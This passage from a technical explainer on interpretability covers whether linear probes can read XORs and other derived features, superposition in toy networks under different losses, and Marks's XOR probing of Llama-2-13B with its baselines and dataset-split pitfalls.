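| B1 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A readout gives each class of neurons a total weight, shared among the neurons in that class. If the readout has no constant term of its own, there are four unknown total weights and four combinations of the two features' values, so exactly one set of total weights produces each boolean function.

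When both inputs are active, only class A responds, with 0.25, so its weight must be 4 for the AND reading to be 1. When only x₁ is active, A contributes 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 and B1 has to cancel it, so B1's weight is −4. By symmetry, B2's weight is also −4. When neither input is active, all classes output 0.05, so the four weights must sum to zero and C's weight is 4. The weights for A, B1, B2 and C are therefore (4, −4, −4, 4).

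For XOR, the reading must be 0 when both inputs are active, so class A gets a weight of 0. B1 alone must then turn 0.15 into 1, so its weight is 1/0.15, or 6.67. B2 needs the same weight. The weights must again sum to zero, so C gets −13.33. The full set is (0, 6.67, 6.67, −13.33).

Class A contributes nothing to the XOR readout because its neurons stay above zero in all four cases. The two features' effects on these neurons add, so their δ is zero. The information about XOR comes from the other classes, whose neurons switch off in some cases. The smallest class, C, gets the weight with the largest magnitude. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, about 62 belong to class C, and each has a weight of about −0.21 in the XOR readout, compared with 0.06 in the AND readout. These larger weights amplify noise, and a weight penalty discourages them when a researcher fits a probe.

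The table ignores the other inputs, but we can include them for the case Newgas trained on, where exactly three inputs are active. A neuron with these weights then outputs 0.35 if its weights on all three are 0.1, and zero if any of them is −0.25. We calculated the next table from that rule for 1,000 neurons with independent random weights, rather than measuring the trained network.

| Case | AND readout, average | Standard deviation | XOR readout, average | Standard deviation |
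|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Only one | 0 | 0.06 | 1.31 | 0.08 |
| Both | 1.05 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

The readouts still work, although they were calculated for a layer with no interference. The XOR reading is 2.7 times as noisy as the AND reading when neither input is active. With a threshold of 1, it should still be wrong on fewer than one in a thousand inputs in each of the four cases. Newgas trained the layer only on AND, so XOR became readable as a by-product.

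### How much depends on training

Newgas also froze the first layer at random weights and trained only the readout. The readout weights formed a similar pattern, and the loss was worse by only a constant factor. Most of the network's performance evidently comes from randomly mixing the inputs and then applying ReLU, as in Hänni and colleagues' proof, and the two-valued weights improve it further. Newgas concludes more broadly that any boolean function can be read, with some error, from sparse features stored along sufficiently random directions. This conclusion depends on the ReLU, because with random directions alone the four combinations of two features form a parallelogram, and a linear probe can't read XOR from a parallelogram.

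It is less clear why training produces a dense layer rather than a sparse one. Newgas estimates that the variance of a reading grows with k²/d in the dense layer and with k/(√d log²m) in the sparse construction, so the dense layer should have the lower variance when k is well below √d/log²m. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, √d/log²m is only about 1.5, while the network had three active inputs. The estimate leaves out constants and, as Newgas says, relies on approximations without rigorous proof, so it cannot show which layer has the lower variance at this size. The sparse construction would also connect each neuron to 67% of the inputs here, so it would not be very sparse. Weight decay, which Newgas also mentions, is a simpler explanation, because it penalises squared weights and so favours spreading a computation over many small ones.

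When about ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, training tended to settle on one of two poorer solutions instead, especially in layers with no more neurons than inputs. In one, the first layer barely changed from its initial weights, and the learning happened in the readout. In the other, the network predicted roughly 0.4(x₁ + x₂) for each AND.

The 0.4 is the value of w that minimizes the total squared error when the prediction is w(x₁ + x₂) and the three cases count equally. That error is w² + (2w − 1)². The network has stopped computing AND and instead outputs the best multiple of x₁ + x₂. A threshold of 0.6 would still pick out the AND from this output, but no threshold would pick out the XOR. More active inputs therefore add noise to the reading of derived features, and can also stop training from producing the nonlinear response that the reading depends on.

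Toy models of this kind can be misleading. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* re-examines a related model that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. The model's advantage came from an unintended mixing of inputs in the training labels and vanished without it. Newgas's model doesn't have this fault because its labels are exact ANDs, but its inputs are separate numbers, not features in superposition. Newgas did not look for the circuit in a language model.

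*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) found that training can also produce a different layout in small networks trained on boolean formulas like "(x₃ and x₆) or (x₂ and x₄) or (x₇ and x₉)". The two inputs to each AND shared a group of neurons. In the group for x₃ and x₆, for example, each neuron computed a version of ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − b), where b is a learned constant. Adler and Shavit's theoretical design works the same way. As the formulas grew, the networks ran out of room for these groups, their accuracy fell, and training did not find another method.

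In Newgas's layer, every input feeds into every neuron, so the XOR of any pair is readable. In a layer with separate groups of neurons, x₃ and x₄ belong to different ANDs and share neurons only where their groups overlap. If they share no neurons, δ is zero and their XOR is unreadable from that layer. Whether XORs of unrelated features are readable in a trained network therefore depends on how widely the network spreads its computations across neurons.

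### XORs that nobody needs

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, found that probes on the language model Llama-2-13B could read XORs with no evident purpose, such as whether exactly one of "true" and "banana" was present. There are several possible explanations, most of them from informal discussion of his results, and more than one may be right.

A commenter called Hoagy proposed that the XOR becomes readable without the network computing it, because the network computes the two features with shared parts and each comes out slightly differently when the other is present. Two features might rely on the same attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. A head has a limited amount of attention to divide, so when it carries one feature it carries less of the other. Neurons that serve both features could saturate in a similar way. The activations when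 both are present would then differ slightly from the sum of the two separate effects, making δ non-zero. If this is right, XORs should be readable even in small models, but with a narrow gap between true and false cases that widens as a network packs more computation into the same parts. Hoagy expected accuracy on XOR to exceed 50% in small models, but that would be weak evidence, since a linear probe can reach 75% without any nonlinear response.

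Newgas's account is similar but also explains why the network would mix the features. If a layer needs any nonlinear function of its inputs, spreading the computation across all the neurons is efficient because errors average out. Two unrelated tasks in the same layer could then share one dense circuit, and a probe could combine inputs from both. This predicts readable XORs wherever a layer computes many boolean functions over sparse inputs, including XORs of pairs that no function uses.

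Redundancy among features may also make their XORs linearly readable. Fabien Roger tested this by passing made-up vectors of +1s and −1s, in which each entry was a feature, through ten randomly initialised ReLU layers. Each layer added its output to its input. XORs were linearly readable when the vector consisted of many copies of a shorter one, but not when every entry was independent.

Redundancy may help because it reduces the number of distinct pairs of entries. A vector of 1,000 independent entries has 499,500 pairs, and all the entries are active at once, so any two of them make up a tiny part of each neuron's input. If the vector is instead 100 copies of ten entries, there are only 45 distinct pairs, and each entry has a large influence on every neuron. Input sparsity has much the same effect in Hänni and colleagues' random layers, where only a few inputs contribute at a time. Roger's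 result predicts that XORs of redundant features are readable without any training. Marks shuffled the weights of Llama-2-13B as a control, and the result led him to reject chance as the explanation for that model. However, random weights are an imperfect test, because a shuffled network may also lose the redundant features that a trained network would feed to its later layers.

Marks gave the most weight to the explanation that probes read XORs using features the network learns for other reasons. Detecting "first name Michael and last name Jordan" is useful to a language model because the combination identifies a famous person, and a probe can use that detector to read the XOR of the two names. A single detector for "true" and "banana" together is unlikely, but many features may each be slightly more common when both words are present than the separate words would predict. A probe could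 add up these weak signals.

This explanation requires a trained network. It predicts that XOR readings will be noisy and vary little compared with readings of basic features, and that results will be worse for pairs with few related features. Marks acknowledged that his probes' near-perfect accuracy was hard to reconcile with this explanation, because such accuracy would require either a great many related features or a few unusually clean ones.

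Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that some XORs are useful. The word "not" reverses the truth of a statement, so computing an XOR with "contains a negation" would help a model judge truth. If XORs are linearly readable because they are useful, those with negation should be more salient than arbitrary ones, and removing them should change the model's output. A broader version of the argument is that early layers compute many combinations of features before it is clear which ones later layers will need. This would also explain XORs of arbitrary pairs, and it suggests that the unused XORs would disappear if training strongly favoured compact networks.

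Shah thought that some XORs are linearly readable because they are useful to the network, and others by accident. He expected derived features to be less salient than basic ones in both cases, because accidental effects should weaken as more features combine, and a network should devote fewer resources to combinations it rarely needs. Nearly all of these explanations predict that XORs will be readable, so readability alone can't distinguish between them. Researchers would learn more by comparing useful pairs with useless ones, measuring the size of the gap, and changing the activations to see whether the output changes.

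### A ceiling on multi-way XORs

The XOR of more than two features is true when an odd number of them are present. A set of n features has 2ⁿ XORs, counting single features and the empty set. Marks worried that if a network represented the XOR of any two features it represented, it would also have to represent XORs of XORs, and so on until it represented all 2ⁿ. A theorem by Jürgen Forster rules this out for features that can occur in any combination.

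The XORs of n boolean features form a table with a row for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and a column for each of the 2ⁿ XORs. Each entry is −1 if the XOR is true and +1 if it is false. If linear probes on d-dimensional activations got every entry right, their scores, measured from their thresholds, would form a second table with the same signs and rank at most d + 1. The sign-rank of a table is the lowest rank of any table with the same signs (Hatami, Hatami and colleagues, 2022, *Lower Bound Methods for Sign-rank and their Limitations*), so d + 1 would have to be at least the sign-rank of the first table.

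Forster's method finds a lower bound on the sign-rank from the margin, the distance between a point and a probe's boundary after scaling the points and probe weights to length 1. If even the best arrangement has a small average margin, the sign-rank must be large. Any two different XORs agree on exactly half of the inputs, so the columns of the table are orthogonal. The average margin therefore can't exceed 2^(−n/2), and the sign-rank is at least the inverse of that limit, 2^(n/2).

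A model with 4,096 dimensions, such as Llama-2-7B, could make every multi-way XOR linearly readable for at most 24 features. Doing the same for 100 features would take about 10¹⁵ dimensions. XORs of two features need far fewer. For 100 features, 5,050 dimensions are enough to represent every feature and every pairwise AND separately, and a linear probe can read all the two-way XORs from those.

The bound assumes that all 2ⁿ inputs can occur, but input sparsity rules out most of them. If at most two of the 100 features are present at once, the XOR of any subset equals the sum of its features minus twice the sum of its pairwise ANDs. The same 5,050 dimensions then make all 2¹⁰⁰ XORs readable. If three can be present, a three-way XOR also needs the AND of all three features, with a weight of 4. In Newgas's layer, three inputs divide the neurons into eight classes, and the smallest would contain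 about 16 of the 1,000 neurons. Newgas notes that the error grows quickly with the number of inputs. Accidental XORs of many features should therefore become hard to read well before the network reaches Forster's limit.

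## How the network's training loss and input sparsity decide which features it holds

A linear probe can only find what training has left in the activations. When there are more features than dimensions, a network may reach its lowest loss by storing all of them imprecisely, or by storing some well and dropping the rest. Which option gives the lower loss depends on how many features are active at once and on how the loss weighs one large error against many small ones.

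### Two features in one dimension

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues compress a list of feature values b into fewer dimensions, a = Φb, and then estimate the features as ReLU(Φᵀa + c). Φᵀa measures how far the activations point along each feature's direction, and c is a list of constants. The loss weights the squared error of each estimate by that feature's importance. The smallest case has two features and one dimension, so the activations are a single number.

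Suppose the features are boolean, equally important and independent, and that each is present in a fraction p of inputs. The network could store only the first feature and always output p for the second, which gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p). It could also give the two features opposite directions, so that a = b₁ − b₂, and estimate them as ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a). Both estimates are correct unless both features are present, in which case the features cancel and the network outputs 0 for each. The expected squared error is therefore 2p².

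Sharing the dimension therefore gives the lower loss when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.5, sharing has an error of 0.5, and dropping the second feature has an error of 0.25. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.0475 with dropping. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much, sharing gives the lower loss only when p is below 1/12.

If the network drops the second feature, no probe on this single activation can detect it. If the two features share the dimension, a probe for either one is wrong only when both are present, which happens on one input in 400 at p = 0.05.

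Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size on feature values between 0 and 1, and found that the networks switched sharply between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition, and giving it its own dimension. They also trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions, making each feature 70% as important as the one before. Like the smaller networks, these stored only the most important features when inputs were dense, each in its own dimension. As inputs became sparser, the less important features began to share dimensions, and eventually the most important ones did too.

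A feature's frequency, as well as its importance, affects how the network represents it. When five features were each present 5% of the time, their directions in a two-dimensional space formed a regular pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature more frequent, the other directions moved away from it. The network stopped representing that feature when they made it rare enough.

In these networks, sharing can lower the loss only if a ReLU follows the readout. When only the second feature is present, a is −1, and the ReLU turns this into a correct 0 for the first feature.

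### Dropping features that are no different from the rest

The networks of 2022 were small. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network on 10,000 features, with an average of 50 active at once. They made every feature equally important and equally frequent, so there was no reason to favour any of them.

Narrow networks still split the features into two groups, one with directions of similar, substantial length and one with directions of almost zero length. The networks always stored more features than they had dimensions, so they used superposition and dropped features at the same time. As Guo and colleagues widened the networks, the dropped group shrank until every feature had a direction.

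We can estimate how many dimensions a network needs before it stores a feature instead of dropping it by comparing the loss from each. A dropped feature causes an error whenever it is active, at any network width. A stored feature suffers interference, which grows with the number of active features and falls with the number of dimensions. The two losses become comparable when the number of dimensions is proportional to k log(m/k), where m is the number of features and k is the average number active. For 10,000 features with 50 active, this is about 265 dimensions, using natural logarithms and setting the constant to one.

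Guo and colleagues point out that the same formula gives the number of dimensions that nonlinear sparse decoding needs. Linear probes need more dimensions. With 50 active features in 265 dimensions, the √(k/d) rule gives interference with a standard deviation of 0.43, so a probe with a threshold of 0.5 would misclassify about one in eight absent features as present. A network can therefore store every feature even though each one is hard to read with a linear probe.

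When some features were more frequent than others, the network stored the frequent ones first and needed more dimensions to store all the features. A probe may therefore fail on a rare feature because the network had too few dimensions to store it. When features are equally frequent, a failed probe doesn't suggest that the feature was rare or unimportant, since the network may have stored others just like it.

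### One large error or many small ones

The comparisons so far used a loss exponent of 2. We can see what an exponent of 4 changes in a network with 100 boolean features in 50 dimensions, where one feature is present at a time and each has a purely linear readout. The network can give 50 features a dimension each and ignore the other 50, or it can spread all 100 evenly. In the second case, the limit that Borobia and colleagues give means that a probe that reads 1 for its own feature must read about 0.1 or −0.1 for each of the other 99. Scaling every reading down reduces this leakage but underestimates the feature that is present.

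The errors below follow from this arithmetic, not from a trained network. Each total covers all 100 readings, averaged over which feature is present.

| Arrangement | Reading when present | Readings of the 99 absent features | Total error, exponent 2 | Total error, exponent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half perfect, half ignored | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All slightly wrong, readings × 0.5 | 0.5 | ±0.05 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
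| All slightly wrong, readings × 0.82 | 0.82 | ±0.083 | 0.71 | 0.0056 |

With a loss exponent of 2, ignoring half the features gives the same loss as the best way of sharing dimensions among all of them, and no linear readout from 50 dimensions can achieve a loss below 0.5. With an exponent of 4, sharing reduces the loss by a factor of 8 compared with ignoring half the features, or by a factor of 89 with the best multiplier, 0.82. Sharing with that multiplier has a higher squared error than ignoring half the features, so which of these two networks has the lower loss depends on the exponent.

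In Elhage and colleagues' networks, features shared dimensions under squared error because a ReLU after the readout removed much of the interference. In this example nothing follows the readout, so all of the interference counts as error.

### A model that seemed to compute in superposition

The exponent mattered in a dispute over computation in superposition, which means computing more nonlinear functions in a layer than the layer has neurons. In 2025, Braun and colleagues built a small network to test methods that split a network's weights into interpretable parts. It had 100 inputs between −1 and 1 and 50 ReLU neurons, and was trained to output x + ReLU(x) for each input x. A skip connection carried x around the neurons, so the neurons had to compute the 100 ReLU functions.

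Fifty neurons can compute 50 of these functions exactly. Doing that and ignoring the other 50 gives an average squared error of 0.083 per active input. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to the skip connection. Braun and colleagues had placed the inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space and read them back along the same directions. Random directions overlap slightly, so the skip connection added a small mixture of the other inputs to each one, and the neurons could reduce the loss by cancelling part of that mixture. In effect, the training labels were ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix that mixes the inputs.

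The evidence for this explanation is strong. The network's advantage grew with the size of M, at least while M was small, and disappeared when M was removed. When Bhagat and colleagues moved a trained network to labels without the mixture, its loss immediately rose to at least the level reached by ignoring half the functions. The neurons' directions also lay mostly in the 50 directions with the largest eigenvalues of M, where cancelling the mixture helps most. Stefan Heimersheim, an author of the original paper, also co-wrote the paper that corrected it.

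Without the mixture, ignoring half the functions would give almost the lowest possible squared error. Each of the 100 outputs is a weighted sum of the same 50 neurons, so the outputs can vary in only 50 dimensions, whatever the neurons compute. If the 100 targets vary independently and by the same amount, at least half of their variance lies outside those 50 dimensions. The mixture made the targets vary more in some directions than in others, so 50 neurons could capture more than half of the variance.

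### Raising the errors to the fourth power

Lucius Bushnaq, another author of the original paper, suggested a loss that penalizes outlying errors more heavily. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on a version of the network without the skip connection. Each of the 100 inputs was non-zero with a probability of 2%, so about two were active at a time, and the target was the ReLU of each input.

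They trained networks with loss exponents of 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. For each network, they measured the squared error on every feature and divided the standard deviation of these 100 errors by their mean. This ratio is 0 if all the errors are equal, and 1 if half are zero and the other half are equal and nonzero.

| Loss exponent | Spread of error across features | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
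| 2 | 0.999 | About half the functions, ignoring the rest |
| 2.5 to 8 | 0.028 to 0.046 | All 100 functions, about equally well |

Retraining from different random starting weights changed the ratio by at most 0.003. The change happens somewhere between exponents of 2 and 2.5, so the exponent of 4 is not special. The network trained with exponent 4 had a fourth-power loss about 28 times lower than that of a network that computes half the functions perfectly and ignores the rest.

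This measure of spread omits leakage into the outputs of inactive features, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim calculated each feature's error only on inputs where that feature was positive. By the variance argument above, no choice of weights can bring the total squared error more than about 1% below that of ignoring half the functions. Training with a higher exponent makes every feature readable, but it also produces small false readings on features that are absent.

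### How the trained network stores 100 features

The weights from the inputs to the neurons fell into two separate groups, with averages of 0.34 and −0.02. Each feature had large weights on five to seven neurons, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its codeword, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. When a feature is active and positive, the neurons in its codeword switch on, and the small negative weights keep most other neurons off.

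To test whether the choice of neurons identifies the feature, they took the neuron outputs produced by one feature and placed them on another feature's codeword neurons. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the network's largest output was then the one for the second feature. Which neurons are on evidently matters more than the exact sizes of their outputs.

The readout from the neurons was nearly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. A pseudoinverse approximates an inverse for a matrix that has none, and here it recovers the inputs with the lowest squared error a linear readout can achieve. The readout and the pseudoinverse had a cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means identical up to scale. Replacing the trained readout with the pseudoinverse raised the loss by 15%. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim instead tied the readout to the pseudoinverse throughout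 training, the loss was only 5% higher than with a free readout.

The network's output was also too small, at about 0.81 times the correct value when a single feature was active, because shrinking the active output also shrinks the leakage into the many inactive ones. This is close to the best multiplier of 0.82 in the arithmetic example with an exponent of 4, though the match may be partly luck, since that calculation assumes boolean features and evenly spread interference. The shrinkage itself doesn't harm a probe, which has its own scale and threshold.

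Given the codewords, three numbers describe most of the network: the large weight, the small weight and the scale of the readout. A network built from these numbers had a loss 13% higher than the trained network's. With hand-designed codewords that had five neurons each and overlapped as little as possible, the loss was 12% higher. When the designed codewords were not chosen to minimize overlap, the loss was 1.7 to 1.9 times the trained network's. The remaining gap of 12% or 13% comes from the trained network's variation in its large weights and small adjustments to its readout. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim can explain only part of the variation in weights, which is that neurons in more codewords have lower weights.

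The codewords resemble the random sparse connections that Hänni and colleagues proposed for computing ANDs and differ from the dense circuit that Newgas found. The tasks also differ, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network computes a function of each input separately.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also restored the random directions in 1,000 dimensions, which did not change the solution. The spread of error was still low, at 0.06, with 1,000 features, 500 neurons and 500 dimensions, but it was 0.20 with 100 features in 50 dimensions. They did not check whether the last two networks used codewords.

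### What the exponent does to a probe

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim studied the network's own readout. Borobia and colleagues tested more directly whether any linear probe could read the features, by training 400 small networks with different losses, widths, numbers of features and levels of input sparsity. The lowest average interference that any set of probes could achieve was 19 to 32 times the theoretical limit in networks trained with a loss exponent of 2, but within 0.02% of the limit in those trained with an exponent of 4.

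Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many features can be active at once with a linear probe still guaranteed to read every feature. With exponent 2, this guarantee failed with one active feature. With exponent 4, it held for up to about four active features, and this limit rose to about ten as the networks grew to 400 dimensions. They had predicted a limit of 10.8 for the widest networks from the results at the three narrower widths, and they measured 10.5.

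These are worst cases over all possible feature strengths, so a probe may do better on typical inputs. The networks also all learned the same family of tasks. Random, untrained directions did nearly as well as training with exponent 4, whose advantage over them fell from 42% to 18% as the networks grew. The higher exponent therefore seems to help mostly by keeping the network from dropping features, and less by arranging them better.

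### Binary codes from a different loss

In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) found similar codewords in a network whose loss had no exponent. The network received a weighted sum of vectors for a few tokens from a large vocabulary, and had to output equal probabilities for those tokens and almost zero for the rest. Its loss was the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For fixed targets, KL divergence differs only by a constant from cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models.

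A Bloom filter is a compact way to store a set. Each item is assigned a few positions in a list, and adding the item marks all of them. An item passes the membership test if all its positions are marked. Items in the set always pass, but an absent item also passes if other items have marked all its positions.

In Gibson's network, the large input weights gave each token its own set of neurons, called its codeword. The hidden layer turned the differing strengths of these neurons into roughly equal "on" values, and the final readout added up the values in each token's codeword. An absent token received about the same probability as the tokens that were present if all of its neurons were on, but much less if one was off.

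The chance of a false alarm depends heavily on input sparsity. With random codewords of five neurons out of 50, an absent token passes the test about once in 11,000 times when two tokens are present, once in 110 when five are present, and once in nine when ten are present. These figures are calculated for an ideal Bloom filter, not taken from Gibson's experiment. Interference in such a filter is unusual because overlap between the codewords of present tokens makes false alarms less likely, since fewer neurons are then on.

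Gibson's network differs from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's mainly in what it has to output. Gibson's only has to identify which tokens are present, so it can discard their strengths, while theirs has to reproduce a number for each input. Detecting presence is closer to what a probe for a boolean feature does. Gibson's explanation is incomplete because it doesn't account for how close the trained network gets to equal probabilities.

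### Features that occur together

In all of these experiments, the features occurred independently or nearly so. Words in real text are correlated, which changes both how a network arranges them and what a probe can read. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks like those of Elhage and colleagues on passages from Wikipedia, using 10,000 features that each recorded whether a particular word appeared in the passage.

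Interference can help when words tend to occur together. Similar directions for "Christmas" and "December" let the network use one word to help estimate the other, though they can also mislead a probe, as in Vompa's example. If a few patterns of co-occurrence account for most of the variation in the data, a network with room for only those patterns can still estimate many words, even with a linear readout.

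Prieto and colleagues classify features by R², the share of a feature's variance that a decoder accounts for. A feature is in linear superposition if its direction overlaps with others and a linear decoder reaches a chosen R² cut-off. It is in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder reaches it. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the twelve month names with an R² of 0.98, although no month's direction was orthogonal to the others. In a network with 800 dimensions, with an R² cut-off of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 were in nonlinear superposition.

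A linear probe can detect a feature reliably even when its R² is low. In the earlier example of 10,000 independent features in 1,000 dimensions, with 10 active at once, a linear probe with the right threshold almost never made a mistake. But each feature is present in only 0.1% of inputs, so its variance is about 0.001, while the variance of the interference is 0.01, and the best linear estimate has an R² of only about 0.1. Many of the 4,073 words might therefore still be detectable with a linear probe, but Prieto and colleagues' measure does not test this.

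Helpful interference also makes a high score harder to interpret. The network estimated "Beatles" and the band members' surnames with an R² above 0.5 in real passages, but with an R² near zero when it received only the word itself. The other words improved the estimate in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". A probe trained on such activations may detect the words that usually appear near a word more than the word itself, and lose accuracy when the word appears in an unusual context.

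Training conditions also affect how much the network relies on co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues found that related words clustered more when the network had few dimensions or when training used weight decay. To filter out interference, the network needs a direction of length about 1 for every feature it stores, so the sum of its squared weights roughly equals the number of features. Storing only the main patterns of co-occurrence reduces this sum to the number of dimensions. Unlike a penalty on a probe's weights, weight decay therefore pushes the network itself towards storing those patterns.

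### From toy regressions to language models

Apart from Gibson's network, these are toy regressions, in which a network reproduces or transforms a list of numbers and the loss measures the error in each number. Language models train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Cross-entropy has no exponent to raise from 2 to 4. A literature search found no experiment that tested the exponent's effect in a language model.

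Cross-entropy penalizes severe failures heavily. The loss is 0.69 when the correct token gets a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 when it gets 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. But the loss measures error in the token prediction, not in each feature. A large error in a feature adds nothing to the loss if it doesn't change the prediction, so training could still drop features that rarely matter.

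The result for exponent 2, where the network ignored half the functions, probably depends on the linear readout as much as on the exponent. Elhage and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues also used squared error, but their networks applied a ReLU after the readout, which filtered out interference, and stored many more features than dimensions. In a language model, later layers apply nonlinear functions, and the last step turns the scores into probabilities, which suppresses small false readings in a similar way.

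A transformer's skip connections can also keep a feature readable when a layer's neurons ignore it. Gibson's network has such a connection and trains on a loss equivalent to cross-entropy, so it is the closest of these models to a language model. But it has only one layer and trains on random sets of tokens, and Gibson says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

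## Testing a language model for XOR features

Several mechanisms could make the XOR of two unrelated features readable by a probe, but whether it is readable in a particular model has to be tested. Marks tested Llama-2-13B in January 2024, expecting to refute Shah's claim that language models often represent XORs that have no obvious use to them. His probes read every XOR he tried almost perfectly, but the strength of this evidence depends on the examples, the baseline and the controls.

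### Choosing the features and the examples

The two features should be easy to read separately, and their XOR should have no meaning of its own that the model might track. Marks took 1,500 statements about cities, such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", and 1,500 negations of such statements. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The first feature is whether the text starts with "Alice", and the second is whether it contains "not". Each of the four combinations has 750 examples.

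Marks also labelled each statement as true or false, but XORs with this third feature are harder to interpret. The XOR of "contains 'not'" and "is true" is 1 exactly when the city is in the country named. For example, the statement that Chicago is not in the United States contains "not" and is false, so the XOR is 1. It would be useful for a model that has learned geography to represent this match directly, and the model may compute the statement's truth from it. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" has no such meaning. Shah thought a model might usefully combine many features with "not", so it helps that Marks also tried a version without negation, in which random text from the model was followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

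The researcher then chooses a layer and a token. In a model that processes text from left to right, only a token at or after the second of the two words can carry information about both. Marks used the final token, which is a full stop in every statement, so the token's identity doesn't reveal the label. He chose layer 14 because he had used it in earlier work, rather than for its XOR score. He fitted each probe by logistic regression on 2,400 statements (80%) and tested it on the other 600. Logistic regression converts a probe's score into a probability and finds the weights that make the correct labels most probable.

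### Why the score to beat is 75%

A probe for an ordinary feature has to beat 50% accuracy if half the examples are positive, but a probe for XOR has to beat 75% if the four combinations of the two features are equally common. A probe for OR already predicts XOR with 75% accuracy, because it is wrong only when both features are present.

A linear probe can correctly classify three of the four combinations of two features, so its baseline accuracy on XOR is higher when the fourth is rare. If two independent features are each present in 20% of examples, both are present in 4%, and an OR probe scores 96% on their XOR. Making half the examples XOR-true and half XOR-false raises this score to 97%, because most of the XOR-false examples still have neither feature. The researcher therefore has to use equal numbers of all four combinations.

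A fitted probe can also score well below 75%, because logistic regression doesn't directly maximise accuracy. If the cases are equally common and the activations are a plain sum of feature directions, its best solution sets every weight to zero and gives each example a probability of one half. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, placed two boolean features along random directions in 64 dimensions and fitted a linear probe to tell whether they were equal, which is the negation of XOR. The linear probe scored 50.1%, while a probe that could also multiply activations scored 100%.

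A score between 50% and 75% is therefore ambiguous. The table compares an OR probe with a probe along a weak but real XOR direction, where XOR-true examples average one standard deviation higher than XOR-false ones. The figures are calculated, not measured in a network.

| Probe | Neither | Only first | Only second | Both | All four cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR probe, no XOR direction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0.50 |
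| Weak XOR direction | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% | 0.76 |

The OR probe has higher accuracy, but only the other probe has found information about XOR. Measuring accuracy separately in each case shows the difference, as does the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. If the four cases are equally common and equally noisy, and there is no XOR direction, every linear probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5.

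### What Marks found

Near-perfect accuracy on the XOR of "Alice" and "not" is far above the 75% baseline. Marks also ran a stricter test. He split the statements into those with "not" and those without, and subtracted each group's average activations from the activations of every statement in it. Both groups then have the same average, so a linear probe can no longer tell them apart well.

The subtraction also lowers the XOR baseline to 50%. If the activations were a sum of feature directions, "Alice" statements with and without "not" would now have the same activations, although only one of the two kinds is XOR-true, so the OR probe would lose its advantage. Marks's probes still had good accuracy on the XOR of "Alice" and "not", and on the XOR of "not" and truth.

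The XOR was much less salient than the two features it combines. Marks looked at the principal components of the activations, which are directions ordered from most to least variance. The first component separated statements with and without "not", and the third separated "Alice" from "Bob". The XOR of these two features became visible only from about the sixth component.

As a control, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which erases what the model learned in training but keeps many basic statistics of the weights. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", because a word enters even a shuffled network as the same vector every time. The XOR probe no longer scored above 75%, and probes could not read whether a statement was true. Since the examples and fitting method were the same, this suggests that the original XOR score came from the trained model and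 not from the probe. Shuffling may also remove redundant features, so the control doesn't show that training produced the XOR for a purpose.

### A small dataset and a leaky split

Commenters asked how some probes on the shuffled network had scored below 50%, since a probe with nothing to find should score about 50%. The explanation involves both the size of the dataset and the way Marks split it.

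Llama-2-13B has 5,120 activations per token, so a probe has 5,121 parameters, including its constant. With only 2,400 training examples, it can normally fit any labelling perfectly, even a random one, so a perfect score on the training data is not evidence that the activations contain the feature. When the feature is missing, the probe fits accidental patterns, such as a country that appears in more true statements than false ones.

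Those accidents reverse in the test data if the full dataset is exactly balanced. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If the five true ones and three of the false ones are in the training set, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that has learned to associate India with truth gets both wrong.

A statement and its negation can cause the same problem. They mention the same city and start with the same name, but only one contains "not", so they have opposite values for the XOR of "Alice" and "not". If the two are split between the training and test sets, a probe that has memorised the city will tend to answer wrongly. This lowers the score for that XOR, so it can't explain the near-perfect result. But it could raise the score for the XOR of "not" and truth, which has the same value for a statement and its negation.

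Keeping each statement and its negation in the same part of the split solves both problems for the XOR of "Alice" and "not", because every city and country is then balanced within each part. One commenter suggested drawing both parts at random with replacement instead, which removes the opposite imbalance but allows the same statement to appear in both parts.

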